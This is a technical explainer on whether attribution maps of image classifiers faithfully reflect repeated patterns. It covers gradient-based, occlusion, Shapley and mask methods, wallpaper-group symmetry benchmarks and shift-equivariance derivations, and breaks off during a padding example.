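# Whether high-accuracy image classifiers give explanations that match the structure of their data: attribution failures on repeated patterns

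## Image classifiers, attribution maps and images built from repeated parts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra" or "chain-link fence", usually with a confidence score. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training on labelled examples sets their millions of internal numbers, but nobody writes down the resulting rule, so nobody can look up why a picture got its label. A common way to try to explain the label is an attribution map, an array the size of the image that scores each pixel or region for its part in the classifier's output. People mostly view it as a coloured overlay, also called a saliency map or heatmap.

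Images made of repeated parts are useful for examining attribution maps because anyone can see which regions are the same. In one constructed example, a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of a 32-by-32 tile repeated eight times across and eight times down. A classifier correctly identifies the kind of symmetry in the tiling with 99% confidence. The attribution map for this decision has a single bright spot over a tile near the upper left and is dark over the other 63 tiles, even though their pixels are identical.

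The sizes here match those of the images that Funk and Liu (2023) generated to train a small network in *EscherNet 101*. Their own maps look quite different, with peaks spread evenly over the pattern. Similar but less clear-cut cases than the constructed one occur with photographs. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) uses a picture of several chainsaws to illustrate that Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, may handle multiple instances of a class badly. In *CAMERAS* (2021), maps from two high-performing networks have high scores at the individual knots of a chain-link fence.

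A copy is one occurrence of the repeated element. In a periodic image, the unit cell is the smallest block that produces the whole image when shifted and repeated, and the period is the length of the shift. If $I(u)$ is the brightness at position $u$, then $I(u+p)=I(u)$ for every period shift $p$; in the example, the basic shifts are $(32,0)$ and $(0,32)$. Three chainsaws on a lawn are copies without a period, and they are only roughly identical, since each has its own angle and lighting. In synthetic tilings, the block repeats exactly. Guo, Qin and Agar (2023), in *Understanding Experimental Data by Identifying Symmetries with Deep Learning*, rotate and mirror a small motif to form a rectangular block, then shift and repeat that block to fill the image. They label each image with its wallpaper group, one of the 17 possible sets of symmetries of a periodic pattern in the plane.

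### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. It then labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) computes this score by sliding small filters over the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The stride is the distance between positions. The ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero. The output is a feature map, a grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. *Identifying preflare spectral features using explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a solar-physics paper, illustrates this with a filter whose weights are $(-1, 0, 1)$. When that filter slides at stride one along a row of pixels 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 …, which has a period of three, it produces 1, 0, −1, 1,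 0, −1, …, which ReLU changes to 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …. Every copy of the repeated part gets the same response because the filter's weights stay the same along the row.

Pooling then shrinks the feature map, for instance by keeping the larger value in each pair of neighbours, which turns the row into 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Each value now covers two positions, so the row repeats only every six pixels of the image, and neighbouring copies no longer produce the same values. This generally happens when the pooling step or stride does not divide the period.

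The edges of the image also cause problems. Networks commonly add a frame of zeros around the image (zero-padding) so that the output keeps its size, and a tile at the border then has zeros where an interior tile has a neighbour. *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* (2018) found that padding raised the error rate at the edges by up to 35% in a network that labels every pixel. *Mind the Pad* (2020) showed the cause by giving a traffic-light detector an input of all zeros. The feature maps should have been uniform, but from the second layer on, their values deviated along the edges, and differently on the left than on the other three sides.

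After several rounds of filtering and pooling, the last layers combine the feature maps into class scores. In many networks these layers are fully connected, so each position in the feature map has its own weight. Such a network can therefore give all the weight to one corner.

A vision transformer, by contrast, cuts the image into patches that do not overlap, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds one further list, the class token (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?*). Layers of attention then mix the lists, so that every patch can influence every other one, and the class score comes from the final state of the class token. The patches form a regular grid, and *DAVE* (2026) found that this grid leaves artefacts in attribution maps that stay much the same from one image to the next. When the picture is tiled, a regular lattice in the map may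 therefore come from the network's patches rather than the tiles.

### The attribution methods

A toy example shows how much the methods differ in what they measure. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$, and the score is their product, $S=x_1x_2=6$. Both pixels are necessary, since setting either to zero makes the score zero.

The simplest method is the gradient:

$$R_i=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

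The gradient measures how the score would change if pixel $i$ became very slightly brighter. In the toy example it is $(3,2)$. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes the method's best-known weakness, saturation. Once small changes to the input of a unit in the network no longer change its output, the gradient there is zero, and the pixels that brought the unit to that level look unimportant.

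Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the pixel's value:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is what the pixel would contribute if the score were a linear function of the image with that slope. In the toy example, the values are $(6,6)$, which add up to twice the actual score. A pixel with value zero always gets zero attribution, a restriction that Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) call unjustified in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. In a black-and-white tiling with black coded as zero, all the black pixels get zero attribution, however the network uses them.

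Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The result is each pixel's share of the difference between the baseline's score and the image's score. In the toy example, with a baseline of zeros, the slope for the first pixel grows from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5; multiplied by 2, this gives 3. The second pixel also gets 3, and the shares add up to the score of 6. This property is called completeness, and it holds for any baseline. As Kindermans and colleagues stress, however, the method does not determine which baseline to use, and the map can change a great deal with the choice. With a black baseline, black pixels again get a share of zero.

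Deconvolution and guided backpropagation look for the patterns in the image that excite the units behind the score. Both carry a signal backwards through the network as the gradient does, and they differ from it only at the ReLUs. Let $a$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives on the way back. Then the signal that continues is

$$\text{gradient: } R\cdot 1[a>0]\qquad \text{deconvolution: } R\cdot 1[R>0]\qquad \text{guided: } R\cdot 1[a>0]\cdot 1[R>0]$$

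where $1[\cdot]$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Take four units with $a=(1,-1,1,-1)$ and an arriving signal of $(0.4,\,1.1,\,-0.5,\,-0.1)$. The gradient rule passes on $(0.4,0,-0.5,0)$, deconvolution $(0.4,1.1,0,0)$ and guided backpropagation $(0.4,0,0,0)$. Deconvolution lets the largest signal through a unit that was switched off for this image, which is a first hint that it may mislead.

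Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a region $A$, writes $x_{\setminus A}$ for the image with that region replaced, and records the drop:

$$R_A=S_c(x)-S_c(x_{\setminus A})$$

The method therefore measures how much the score depends on that region while the rest of the image stays visible. In the toy example the values are $(6,6)$, because removing either pixel reduces the score to zero. *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) describes setting a small square to zero, measuring the change in the probability of the correct class, and moving to the next square. This procedure showed that water and splashes also affected the output of a network meant to recognise whales by the callosities on their skin.

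Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's reward among its members. Let $v(T)$ be the score when only the pixels in a set $T$ are visible and the other pixels have baseline values, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ pixels. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big]$$

This is the average difference that pixel $i$ makes when the pixels appear one at a time in random order. In the toy example, the pixel that appears first adds nothing and the one that appears second adds 6, so each averages 3. The sum covers every possible subset, and even 64 whole tiles in place of pixels have about $1.8\times10^{19}$ subsets, so practical versions estimate the value from samples. Shapley values also give identical scores to symmetric features with identical values, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable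 AI* (2024) lists among the desirable properties of an attribution method. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the function's output, so two tiles that look the same are not symmetric if the network gives their positions different weights.

Class activation maps, of which Grad-CAM is the best-known kind, are made from the last convolutional layer. The method adds up that layer's feature maps, each weighted by its importance for the class, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The maps show roughly where class-related features occur, on a grid much coarser than the pixels.

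Optimised masks search for a sufficient region, a part of the image that preserves the output when the rest is replaced. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a typical objective is

$$\min_m\;\lambda\sum_i m_i-S_c\big(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot x'\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a pixel. The search looks for the smallest part of the picture that is enough for the decision. For a tiling this matters a lot. If any one tile is enough by itself (redundant evidence), a mask that keeps one tile and drops 63 identical ones is a correct result.

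### Faithful and plausible

An attribution map is faithful if it correctly shows what the classifier uses, and plausible if it matches what people expect the classifier to use. A map with a single bright tile looks wrong to most people, but it is still faithful if the classifier relies on that tile alone. A plausible map may have little to do with what the classifier uses.

The second possibility does occur. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews experiments in which several methods produced nearly the same maps after the experimenters replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones. In many cases the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training and uses no classifier. The maps still looked sensible because people readily notice edges.

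Work on regular structures has often treated plausible attribution maps as faithful ones. Ziletti, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Insightful classification of crystal structures using deep learning*, trained a network to sort crystals by symmetry and correctly classified more than 100,000 simulated structures. They took its maps as demonstrating that it uses the same landmarks as a materials scientist. It may well do so, but the maps establish this only if the attribution method is faithful, and their resemblance to expert practice can't show that it is. Funk and Liu similarly take their evenly spaced peaks as a sign that the network has learned translation symmetry. The row of pixels above suggests a simpler explanation, since even one fixed filter with no training responds evenly to an evenly spaced pattern.

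*Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026) presents its attribution maps more cautiously, as only suggestive. It studies the classification of crystals from diffraction patterns, in which small peaks carry much of the information about symmetry. The CNN's map concentrated on the tallest peaks, which fits the suspicion that CNNs give too little weight to the small ones.

### Three places to look for the fault

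The tiling classifier may have learned an unintended rule that depends only on the upper-left tile. Fully connected layers permit this, and training does little to discourage it, because one tile and the period determine the whole image. The attribution map would then be faithful. Classifiers do learn unintended rules. Guo and colleagues trained four networks on tilings made from photographs, and the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of validation images of the same type. On tilings with the same 17 symmetries made from simulated atoms, their accuracy fell to between 45% and 59%. Classifiers of other kinds of images can also learn unintended rules. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that CNNs with high scores on popular benchmarks stay accurate even on images without any meaningful features.

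Another possibility is that the classifier uses all 64 tiles but the attribution method fails to show this. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that hold the network fixed. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, scrambled three quarters of each image to different degrees and left one quarter intact. Guided backpropagation gave the intact quarter the highest scores, while deconvolution on the same network failed to single it out. Attribution methods can also highlight a regular structure that the network doesn't use. Kindermans and colleagues added a fixed pattern of checkered boxes to every image and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it exactly, so every prediction stayed the same. The boxes still appeared in the maps from input times gradient and from Integrated Gradients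 with every baseline they tried.

Lastly, the comparison may be flawed. A viewer may expect an optimised mask to highlight all 64 tiles, which the method is not designed to do. Display choices can mislead just as much. If the tiles score between 0.90 and 1.00 and the software stretches that range from black to white, the lowest-scoring tiles look completely ignored. Numerical tests have similar weaknesses. Nishankar and colleagues found that class activation methods scored best on most networks when the test was whether the map's peak fell inside a box around the object. Testing against exact outlines showed that most of this advantage came from the box test being too easy to pass.

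Comparing attribution methods can sometimes help show whether a fault lies in the network or in the method. *Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation* (2025) found that stacked grey images received unequal scores when they should have counted equally. The paper attributes this to the trained networks because methods with quite different calculations agreed on the inequality. That agreement is reasonable evidence, though methods that all rely on gradients could share a fault.

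### Why accuracy does not settle it

Test accuracy is the fraction of test images whose label comes out right:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}1\big[\arg\max_c S_c(x^{(k)})=y^{(k)}\big]$$

with $M$ images $x^{(k)}$ and true labels $y^{(k)}$. No attribution map appears in the formula, so a bad method or a bad comparison cannot change the result. The classifier's rule matters only through the labels it produces on those particular images. If every test image is perfectly periodic, a network that depends on one tile and a network that compares all 64 can both score 100%.

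High accuracy can even leave a network with little need to use the whole of a pattern. In the solar-physics study, the researchers copied a large set of spectra and inserted a small artificial disturbance at the centre of each copy, so the disturbance was the only difference between the two classes. Networks learned to tell the classes apart almost perfectly, but the Grad-CAM maps from two training runs covered the disturbance unevenly and gave some weight to irrelevant parts of the spectrum. The researchers explain that a network that has found part of the disturbance already classifies nearly everything correctly, so further training does little to make it find the rest. The spectra were one-dimensional, and Grad-CAM itself may have caused some of the unevenness, but the mechanism applies equally to a tiling in which one tile is enough to identify the class.

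Accuracy on a single image is also a poor guide to whether its explanation is reliable. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studied networks that predict how authentic people will judge an image to be. For one attribution method, different architectures' maps of the same image had an average correlation near zero. Within an architecture, the consistency of the maps had only weak, non-significant correlations with the size of the prediction error.

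## Classifiers that reach 99% on periodic patterns without learning their symmetry

In most image tasks, a network can get the right label from local details. For example, a patch of stripes is usually enough to identify a zebra. But a tiling's symmetry label describes how parts of the image relate to each other, so classifying tilings by symmetry is a good way to find out what a network with near-perfect accuracy has learned.

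### The 17 wallpaper groups

A symmetry of a pattern is a movement of the whole plane that leaves the pattern unchanged. Besides the shifts that make it periodic, a pattern may have rotations, reflections or glide reflections, which combine a reflection with a shift along the mirror line. The 17 wallpaper groups are the possible combinations of these movements.

The letter F is useful for examples because it has no symmetry of its own. The only symmetries of a sheet of upright Fs in regular rows are shifts, so its group is p1. If each F is paired with a copy turned by 180 degrees, a half turn about the midpoint between the two leaves the whole sheet unchanged, and the group is p2. If each F is instead paired with its mirror image across a vertical line, the group is pm.

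If everything except one upright F is covered, all three patterns look the same, so a single F is not enough to determine the label. One unit cell and its period are enough, because the cell contains both partners. The symmetry group of an image $S$ is the set of all movements $g$ with $g(S)=S$. Funk and Liu point out that two images can have the same group without sharing any edges, contours or brightness values. Attribution maps are poorly suited to this label because they score single locations, and the label depends on pairs of them.

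The groups also overlap. A pattern with quarter-turns (p4) has half-turns too, so it meets every requirement for p2, but its correct label is the group of all its symmetries. Some mistakes are therefore much closer to the truth than others.

### EscherNet 101

Funk and Liu started each pattern from a random patch of grey noise and applied the symmetry operations of one group to it. They gave every group the same average brightness. They shifted, rotated and enlarged each picture at random before cropping it to 128 by 128 pixels. Their network, EscherNet 101, has only four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. After training on 48,000 patterns per group, it correctly classified 98.9% of new patterns. Training on 75 patterns per group was enough for more than 90%.

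Funk and Liu tried to rule out two explanations other than the network having learned symmetry. The first was that local image features were enough to identify the group. They trained a standard classifier on SURF descriptors, which summarise small details such as corners and blobs, using 100 patterns per group. It reached 26.1%, against 93.6% for the network with the same amount of training data. The second was that the network only measured periodicity. A classifier trained on Fourier coefficients, which describe the image as a sum of waves, reached 7.1%, barely above the 5.9% expected from guessing.

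Both controls are weaker than they appear from their accuracies. On patterns without the random shifts, rotations and enlargements, the SURF classifier reached 72.5%, so the patterns contain local cues to their group, and Funk and Liu concede that the network may use some of them. The Fourier classifier received the real and imaginary parts of the coefficients, which change under the random shifts. The magnitudes stay the same under a shift, so a classifier that received those might have done better.

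In a more direct test of symmetry, Funk and Liu took 100 patterns from group p2, all of which the network classified correctly, and put a small grey square at the same place in every unit cell, away from the centres of rotation. This destroys the half-turn symmetry but keeps the shifts, so the correct label becomes p1. The network's predictions did change to p1, even when the square was small. As the squares grew to cover most of the image, the predictions moved to p4 and then p4m, which fits the symmetry of the squares themselves. A control with two squares per cell, placed to preserve the half-turn, would have helped check whether the network predicts p1 whenever a pattern looks odd. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the network responds to symmetry in patterns of the kind it was trained on.

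What the network learned about symmetry depended on the size of the cells. The training images were four to eight cells across. When Funk and Liu widened the range to between two and eight, which doesn't affect the patterns' symmetry, accuracy fell to 62.6%. That average includes patterns at the training sizes, so accuracy on the enlarged ones must have been lower. Two cells across is enough to determine the symmetry group, yet the network assigned many of the enlarged patterns to cmm or p6m, whether or not they shared symmetries with those groups.

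The kind of noise also mattered. When Funk and Liu trained and tested the same network on patterns from an older generator, with cells of the same size but different smoothing and contrast, accuracy with 100 patterns per group was only 57.5% instead of 93.6%. They leave the reason for future work.

### From photographs to simulated atoms

Changing the content while keeping the structure is a more demanding test, and Guo and colleagues built their benchmark for it. They applied the same symmetry operations to three kinds of material: crops from the ImageNet photograph collection (10 million images), simulated atoms (2 million) and random noise (2 million). Every image shows at least four repeats. The four networks that trained on photographs alone all lost accuracy on the atoms, but not equally:

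| Network | Accuracy on new photograph tilings | Accuracy on simulated atoms | Loss on simulated atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.91% | 54.33% | 6.19 |
| DenseNet161 | 99.93% | 58.69% | 5.86 |
| Feature pyramid network | 99.91% | 52.59% | 4.31 |
| XCiT (a transformer) | 99.90% | 45.00% | 10.12 |

Guessing would be right 1 time in 17 (5.9%), so the networks did about eight to ten times better than chance. The 2023 results do not support an earlier statement by Guo, Qin and colleagues, who wrote in a 2022 conference abstract that accuracy on a different type of data set was "only slightly better than a random guess". That may have been true of the networks they were using then (ResNet34 and VGG-19).

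The loss in the last column depends on how much probability a network gave to the correct label. If it is the usual cross-entropy, a network that spread its probability evenly over all 17 groups would have a loss of $\ln 17\approx 2.83$. All four networks had a higher loss than that on the atoms, even though they were right about half the time, so they were often very confident when wrong. A high confidence score on an unfamiliar kind of tiling is therefore poor evidence that the network has found the tiling's symmetry.

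Guo and colleagues then tried a simpler question with three answers: no rotation axis, a 2-fold axis (half-turns) or a 3-fold axis (turns of 120 degrees). Accuracy was 96.18% on new photograph tilings and 48.7% on atoms, where guessing among equally large classes would give 33.3%. Anyone who knows which of the 17 groups a pattern belongs to also knows its rotations, so on comparable images the three-way question should be at least as easy as the original one. It was harder, which suggests that the networks do not work out the group by first finding the rotations.

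### Attempts at repair

Guo and colleagues attribute this failure to the convolutional layers, which are not equivariant to rotation or reflection, so turning an image does not simply turn its feature maps. They first tried transforming the images before training, but neither transform they used improved on the plain images. Accuracy on the atoms was 9% with a Fourier transform and 43% with a Radon transform, which brings out directions by adding up brightness along lines at every angle.

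A filter designed by hand did better. To detect a quarter-turn, it takes a grid of random weights and makes four versions, each turned by a further 90 degrees. It multiplies each version by the same window of the image and adds up the products, which gives four sums $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The output is

$$1-\text{standard deviation}(a,b,c,d)$$

If the window has quarter-turn symmetry about its centre, the four sums are equal and the output is 1. If instead only the top-left corner of the window is bright, with value 1, and the weights in the corners of the grid are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, then those weights are the four sums and the output is about 0.69.

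On a reduced set of five classes, the filter raised accuracy on new content from 55.32% to 88.74%. But the researchers had to choose the regions by hand so that the centre of symmetry was in the right place. The network didn't have to find the centre itself, which left it the easier part of the task, so the gain is better evidence about the filter than about what the network can learn.

They also tried existing equivariant layers, which helped little. This is less surprising given that equivariance makes a network's features rotate when the image rotates, while recognising p4 requires comparing the image with a rotated copy of itself. An older algorithm that Funk and Liu ran on their noise patterns makes this comparison explicitly. It finds the period, then measures how well the image matches rotated and reflected copies of itself. It reached 96.4% without training on labelled patterns.

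More recent work builds symmetry into the network for different purposes. Zhang, Ertekin and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Architecture for Representing Invariance Under Any Space Group*, present a network that adapts its weights to respect any crystal symmetry, but the user must supply the symmetry. *Axis level Symmetry Detection with Group Equivariant Representation* (2025) is about finding reflection axes and the order of rotations in ordinary scenes. Such an answer is easier to check than a class label because an axis is either in the right place or not.

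### Does poor transfer mean that the networks learned no symmetry?

Guo and colleagues conclude that their networks have a limited capacity to grasp symmetry as a physical concept. In the public release of the data, *Wallpaper Group Symmetry Benchmark (ImageNetSYM, NoiseSYM, AtomSYM)*, Guo and Agar likewise warn that models trained on it may rely on statistical shortcuts. Alternatively, the networks may have learned to detect symmetry, but only in images that look like photographs.

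Some of the results favour this alternative. ResNet50's errors on atoms were far from random. It often confused groups that share a basic operation, such as p2 and p6, which both have half-turns. Guo and colleagues report in their 2022 abstract that, after pretraining on other kinds of symmetric images, a network needed only 50 images per class to reach an error of 7.55%, as good as networks trained on 1,000 per class. Something the network learned carried over between materials, though it may have been a general ability to process repetitive images.

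A network could score well above the 5.9% expected by chance without learning symmetry, because the shape of the cell alone narrows down the possible groups. Two of the 17 groups usually have slanted cells, five have rectangular ones, two rhombic, three square and five hexagonal. A network that recognised only these five shapes, and always guessed the same group for each, would be right for five of the 17 groups, or 29%. If the benchmark follows this custom, 29% is a fairer baseline than 5.9%. All four networks beat it, but not by a huge margin.

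Accuracy may also have a ceiling below 100% if some of the simulated cells contain only one or two atoms. A round atom is symmetric, unlike a crop from a photograph, so a cell with one round atom, or two identical ones, always produces a pattern with half-turn symmetry. If the generator used only shifts, it would still label that pattern p1, and a network that correctly detected the half-turns would be marked wrong.

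The best evidence that the training material matters comes from a simpler symmetry. In *Symmetry Perception by Deep Networks*, Sundaram, Sinha and colleagues (2021) trained networks to decide whether the left half of an image mirrors the right half. The images were random noise with a blank band down the middle, and the width of the band differed between training and testing. Several feed-forward networks, which pass the image through their layers once, were perfect on the training widths and still performed well on slightly wider bands. When the band was so wide that the informative pixels were only at the edges, accuracy fell by 20 to 50%. The non-symmetric images that the networks misclassified were no closer to being symmetric than the ones they classified correctly, which suggests that they had not learned a slightly unreliable test for symmetry.

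A recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, did far better. After training on noise, it was nearly perfect at every width and correctly classified 97% of photographs in a test with artificially mirrored images. It needed more steps when the matching pixels were further apart, as expected if it compared the two sides from the middle outwards.

Yet when Sundaram and colleagues trained the same type of network on photographs, it reached 91% on new photographs but failed to generalise to the noise images, although it mostly stayed well above chance. So whether this design learns a rule that carries over to new content depends on what it trains on. Guo and colleagues also trained on photographs and tested on simpler images. The parallel is imperfect because many of the natural photographs were only roughly symmetric, while the tilings are exact. But it suggests using the existing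 benchmark to train on the noise patterns and test on the photographs and atoms. The poor transfer shows that these networks lack a general rule for symmetry, but until someone runs that experiment, it remains unclear how much of a narrower rule they have.

### When ordinary networks can learn a symmetry

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, offer a theory of why such rules so often fail to generalise. They use "symmetry" in a slightly different sense, to mean a transformation that leaves the label unchanged, such as rotating an image of a 5. They trained three common types of network on handwritten digits in eight orientations, leaving out only the upright version of one digit. The networks could in principle have learned from the other digits that orientation doesn't matter, but they did much worse on the missing orientation than on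 ordinary test images, and training for over 1,000 passes through the data didn't help.

The theory treats a very wide network as a machine that compares images. For any two images, the network's architecture determines a similarity, and the prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. Take two digits, each in $N$ orientations, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. Arrange the $2N$ images around a circle so that the digits alternate, and let $K$ be the table of similarities between them. If similarity depends only on how far apart two images are on the circle, each row of $K$ is the previous row shifted by one place, and a Fourier transform gives its eigenvalues $\lambda$, one for each frequency. The error on a single missing image is then

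$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}$$

where $\lambda_N$ belongs to the highest frequency and the angle brackets mean an average over all frequencies.

The formula follows from a standard result for this kind of prediction, that the error at a left-out point $i$ is $[K^{-1}y]_i/[K^{-1}]_{ii}$, where $y$ holds the labels. The labels alternate between $+1$ and $-1$, which is the highest-frequency wave, so $K^{-1}y=y/\lambda_N$. Every diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$ equals the average of $1/\lambda$.

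An example with four images, two orientations of each of two digits, illustrates this. Let each image have similarity 1 to itself, 0.2 to the other orientation of the same digit and 0.5 to both images of the other digit. The eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the error is about 2.5, so the network predicts $-1.5$ where the label is $+1$ and gets the class wrong. If the similarity to the other digit is only 0.1, the eigenvalues become 1.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, the error drops to 0.95 and the class is barely correct. The prediction improves because the two digits look less alike, and the rotation relating the two images of each digit doesn't help in either case.

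Perin and Deny conclude that, in general, an ordinary network succeeds on unseen transformations if the classes are far enough apart or if it was trained on enough nearby transformations to interpolate between them. In their experiments, accuracy rose gradually as they added more orientations, with no sudden jump to suggest that a network had learned the symmetry. The exception is a symmetry that the architecture guarantees. A convolutional network that averages each feature map over all positions before the final decision treats every (wrap-around) shift of an image identically, so its error on a shift missing from training is zero. The same averaging gives no guarantee for rotations, although it made the errors small in practice.

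The theory makes strong assumptions. The exact formula requires infinitely wide networks whose similarities stay fixed during training, two classes arranged as above and one missing image. Real digits do not alternate neatly, so Perin and Deny average the similarities to fit the required form. The result matched trained networks of ordinary size well in most of their tests, but Perin and Deny don't rule out that networks could learn a symmetry if their similarities changed during training.

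This doesn't prove anything directly about wallpaper groups, where the label is the image's own symmetry, but it fits the EscherNet results well. Shifts and rotations do not change a pattern's group, and the network had seen a dense sample of both during training. It had seen only some sizes, and it failed on others. A tiling of atoms differs even more from the training images, since it may not closely resemble any tiling made from photographs, whatever its group.

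### Newer vision models

The closest recent test of the same skill is a puzzle in *SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025), where the task is to find which of four patches has a different wallpaper group from the other three. People got 86.4% right and GPT-5 got 48%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5's explanations were often partly right about neighbouring shapes but did not fit them into the overall pattern.

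Training can improve this somewhat. Alam and colleagues trained four smaller models on 20 other types of visual puzzle, including ones on mirror symmetry and on strips that repeat in one direction. All four then did better on the wallpaper puzzle, which they had not trained on. The largest gain was from 38% to 50%, for Qwen3-VL-4B. With only 100 questions, a gain of that size could be partly luck, but it is more believable because all four models improved. These models are from 2025, so the best current ones may score differently.

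The human results show why a low score may not mean that a concept is missing. People got only 48.4% right on the puzzle with one-directional strips, often because they picked the strip that looked most different at first glance, but few would conclude from this that people have no concept of symmetry.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tests a wider range of models (15 vision encoders and 30 larger foundation models), but on how they group shapes by similarity and complete interrupted outlines. Some models combined high accuracy with human-like grouping, though many did not.

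### What attribution maps could add

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from changing the data and measuring accuracy. Guo and colleagues report no attribution maps. In Funk and Liu's maps, the position of the peaks within each cell is more informative than their even spacing, because a periodic image tends to produce even spacing anyway. The peaks do not always fall on the centres of rotation, so the network may be using evidence elsewhere in the cell. We learn more about what that evidence is from the grey squares and from Funk and Liu's changes to cell size.

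Maps would have been most useful for suggesting what the networks in the photograph experiment relied on. The networks may have used the joins between copies. Opposite edges of a photograph rarely match, so there is usually a visible jump at the border where the generator shifts or rotates a crop. Where it mirrors the crop, the two sides match exactly and there is no jump. A network could tell many of the groups apart just from which joins are visible, but it would then struggle with atoms on an even background, where no joins are visible.

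This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test. If maps of the photograph tilings had high scores along the joins and low ones inside the crops, researchers could blur the joins without breaking the symmetry and measure the accuracy again. The maps alone would not confirm the conjecture, because a network that properly compares the two sides of a mirror line might also produce high scores beside it.

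## What a faithful map of a repeated pattern should look like

Most people expect a correct attribution map of a tiling to repeat along with the tiles. A short calculation supports this, but only for classifiers that ignore position and only for some attribution methods.

### When the map has to repeat

Let $P$ shift an image by $t$ pixels, with the pixels that leave on one side coming back in on the other (wrap-around). Suppose the classifier is invariant to this shift:

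$$S_c(Px)=S_c(x)\quad\text{for every image }x$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to the pixels gives $P^{\top}\nabla S_c(Px)=\nabla S_c(x)$. Since $P$ only moves pixels around, $P^{\top}$ moves them back, and therefore

$$\nabla S_c(Px)=P\,\nabla S_c(x)$$

So the gradient map shifts with the image, which makes the method equivariant. If the image repeats with period $t$, then $Px=x$ and the equation becomes $\nabla S_c(x)=P\,\nabla S_c(x)$, so the map repeats with the same period.

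The classifier must be invariant to one-period shifts of every image, not just tilings. Shifting a tiling by one period leaves it unchanged, so even a classifier that depends only on the upper-left tile gives it the same score. The gradient describes what happens when a single pixel changes, and a tiling with one changed pixel is no longer periodic. An invariant classifier gives that image the same score whichever tile contains the change.

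The calculation works for any rearrangement of pixels, including quarter-turns and reflections. If a classifier ignores orientation as well as position, its gradient map of a p4 pattern has all the symmetries of p4. But a symmetric map doesn't show that the classifier detects symmetry. A classifier that only measures average brightness also has a perfectly symmetric map, because every pixel gets the same score.

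Integrated Gradients follows the same rule if the baseline is uniform, such as a black or grey image. A shift leaves the baseline unchanged, so all the images on the line between the baseline and the picture shift with the picture, and so do their gradients. The argument fails for a baseline of random noise, because a shift changes it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves a similar rule for a variant of the method, using a baseline that rotates or reflects with the image. For the map of a tiling to repeat, such a baseline would also need to have the tiling's period.

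For occlusion, the patches also have to line up with the pattern, so that every patch has a counterpart exactly one period away. With 32-pixel tiles, patches placed every 8 pixels cover the same parts of each tile. Patches placed every 10 pixels cover different parts of neighbouring tiles, so the map repeats only every 160 pixels, the smallest multiple of both 10 and 32.

An optimised mask need not repeat even if the classifier is perfectly invariant. Shifting the best mask by one period gives another mask with the same objective value, so there may be 64 equally good solutions, and the search returns only one. Methods that switch random sets of segments on and off have a milder version of this problem. They give identical tiles equal scores on average over all possible draws, but in any one draw some tiles may appear in more favourable combinations than others. If the segment borders cut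 through the tiles in different places, even the average scores do not repeat.

The rule is also fairly modest. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes weak symmetry, which requires equal scores only when swapping two features changes neither the function nor the input, from strong symmetry, which requires equal scores for every input. If the function is $x_1+x_2$ and the input is $(2,3)$, input times gradient gives scores of 2 and 3, which satisfies weak symmetry but not strong. The rule for tilings is a weak one, so it doesn't apply to three chainsaws at different angles, which may rightly get different scores.

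### Borders, padding and stride

Real networks are rarely invariant to shifts, and a row of six pixels is enough to show why. Let $x=(1,0,1,0,1,0)$, and let the score add up every increase in brightness from one pixel to the next:

$$S(x)=\sum_i\max(0,\;x_{i+1}-x_i)$$

If the row wraps around, so that pixel 1 follows pixel 6, there are three increases and the score is 3. Each increase contributes $+1$ to the gradient at its brighter pixel and $-1$ at its darker one, so the map repeats:

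$$(+1,-1,+1,-1,+1,-1)$$

Without wrap-around, the increase from pixel 6 to pixel 1 disappears. The score is 2 and the gradient is

$$(0,-1,+1,-1,+1,0)$$

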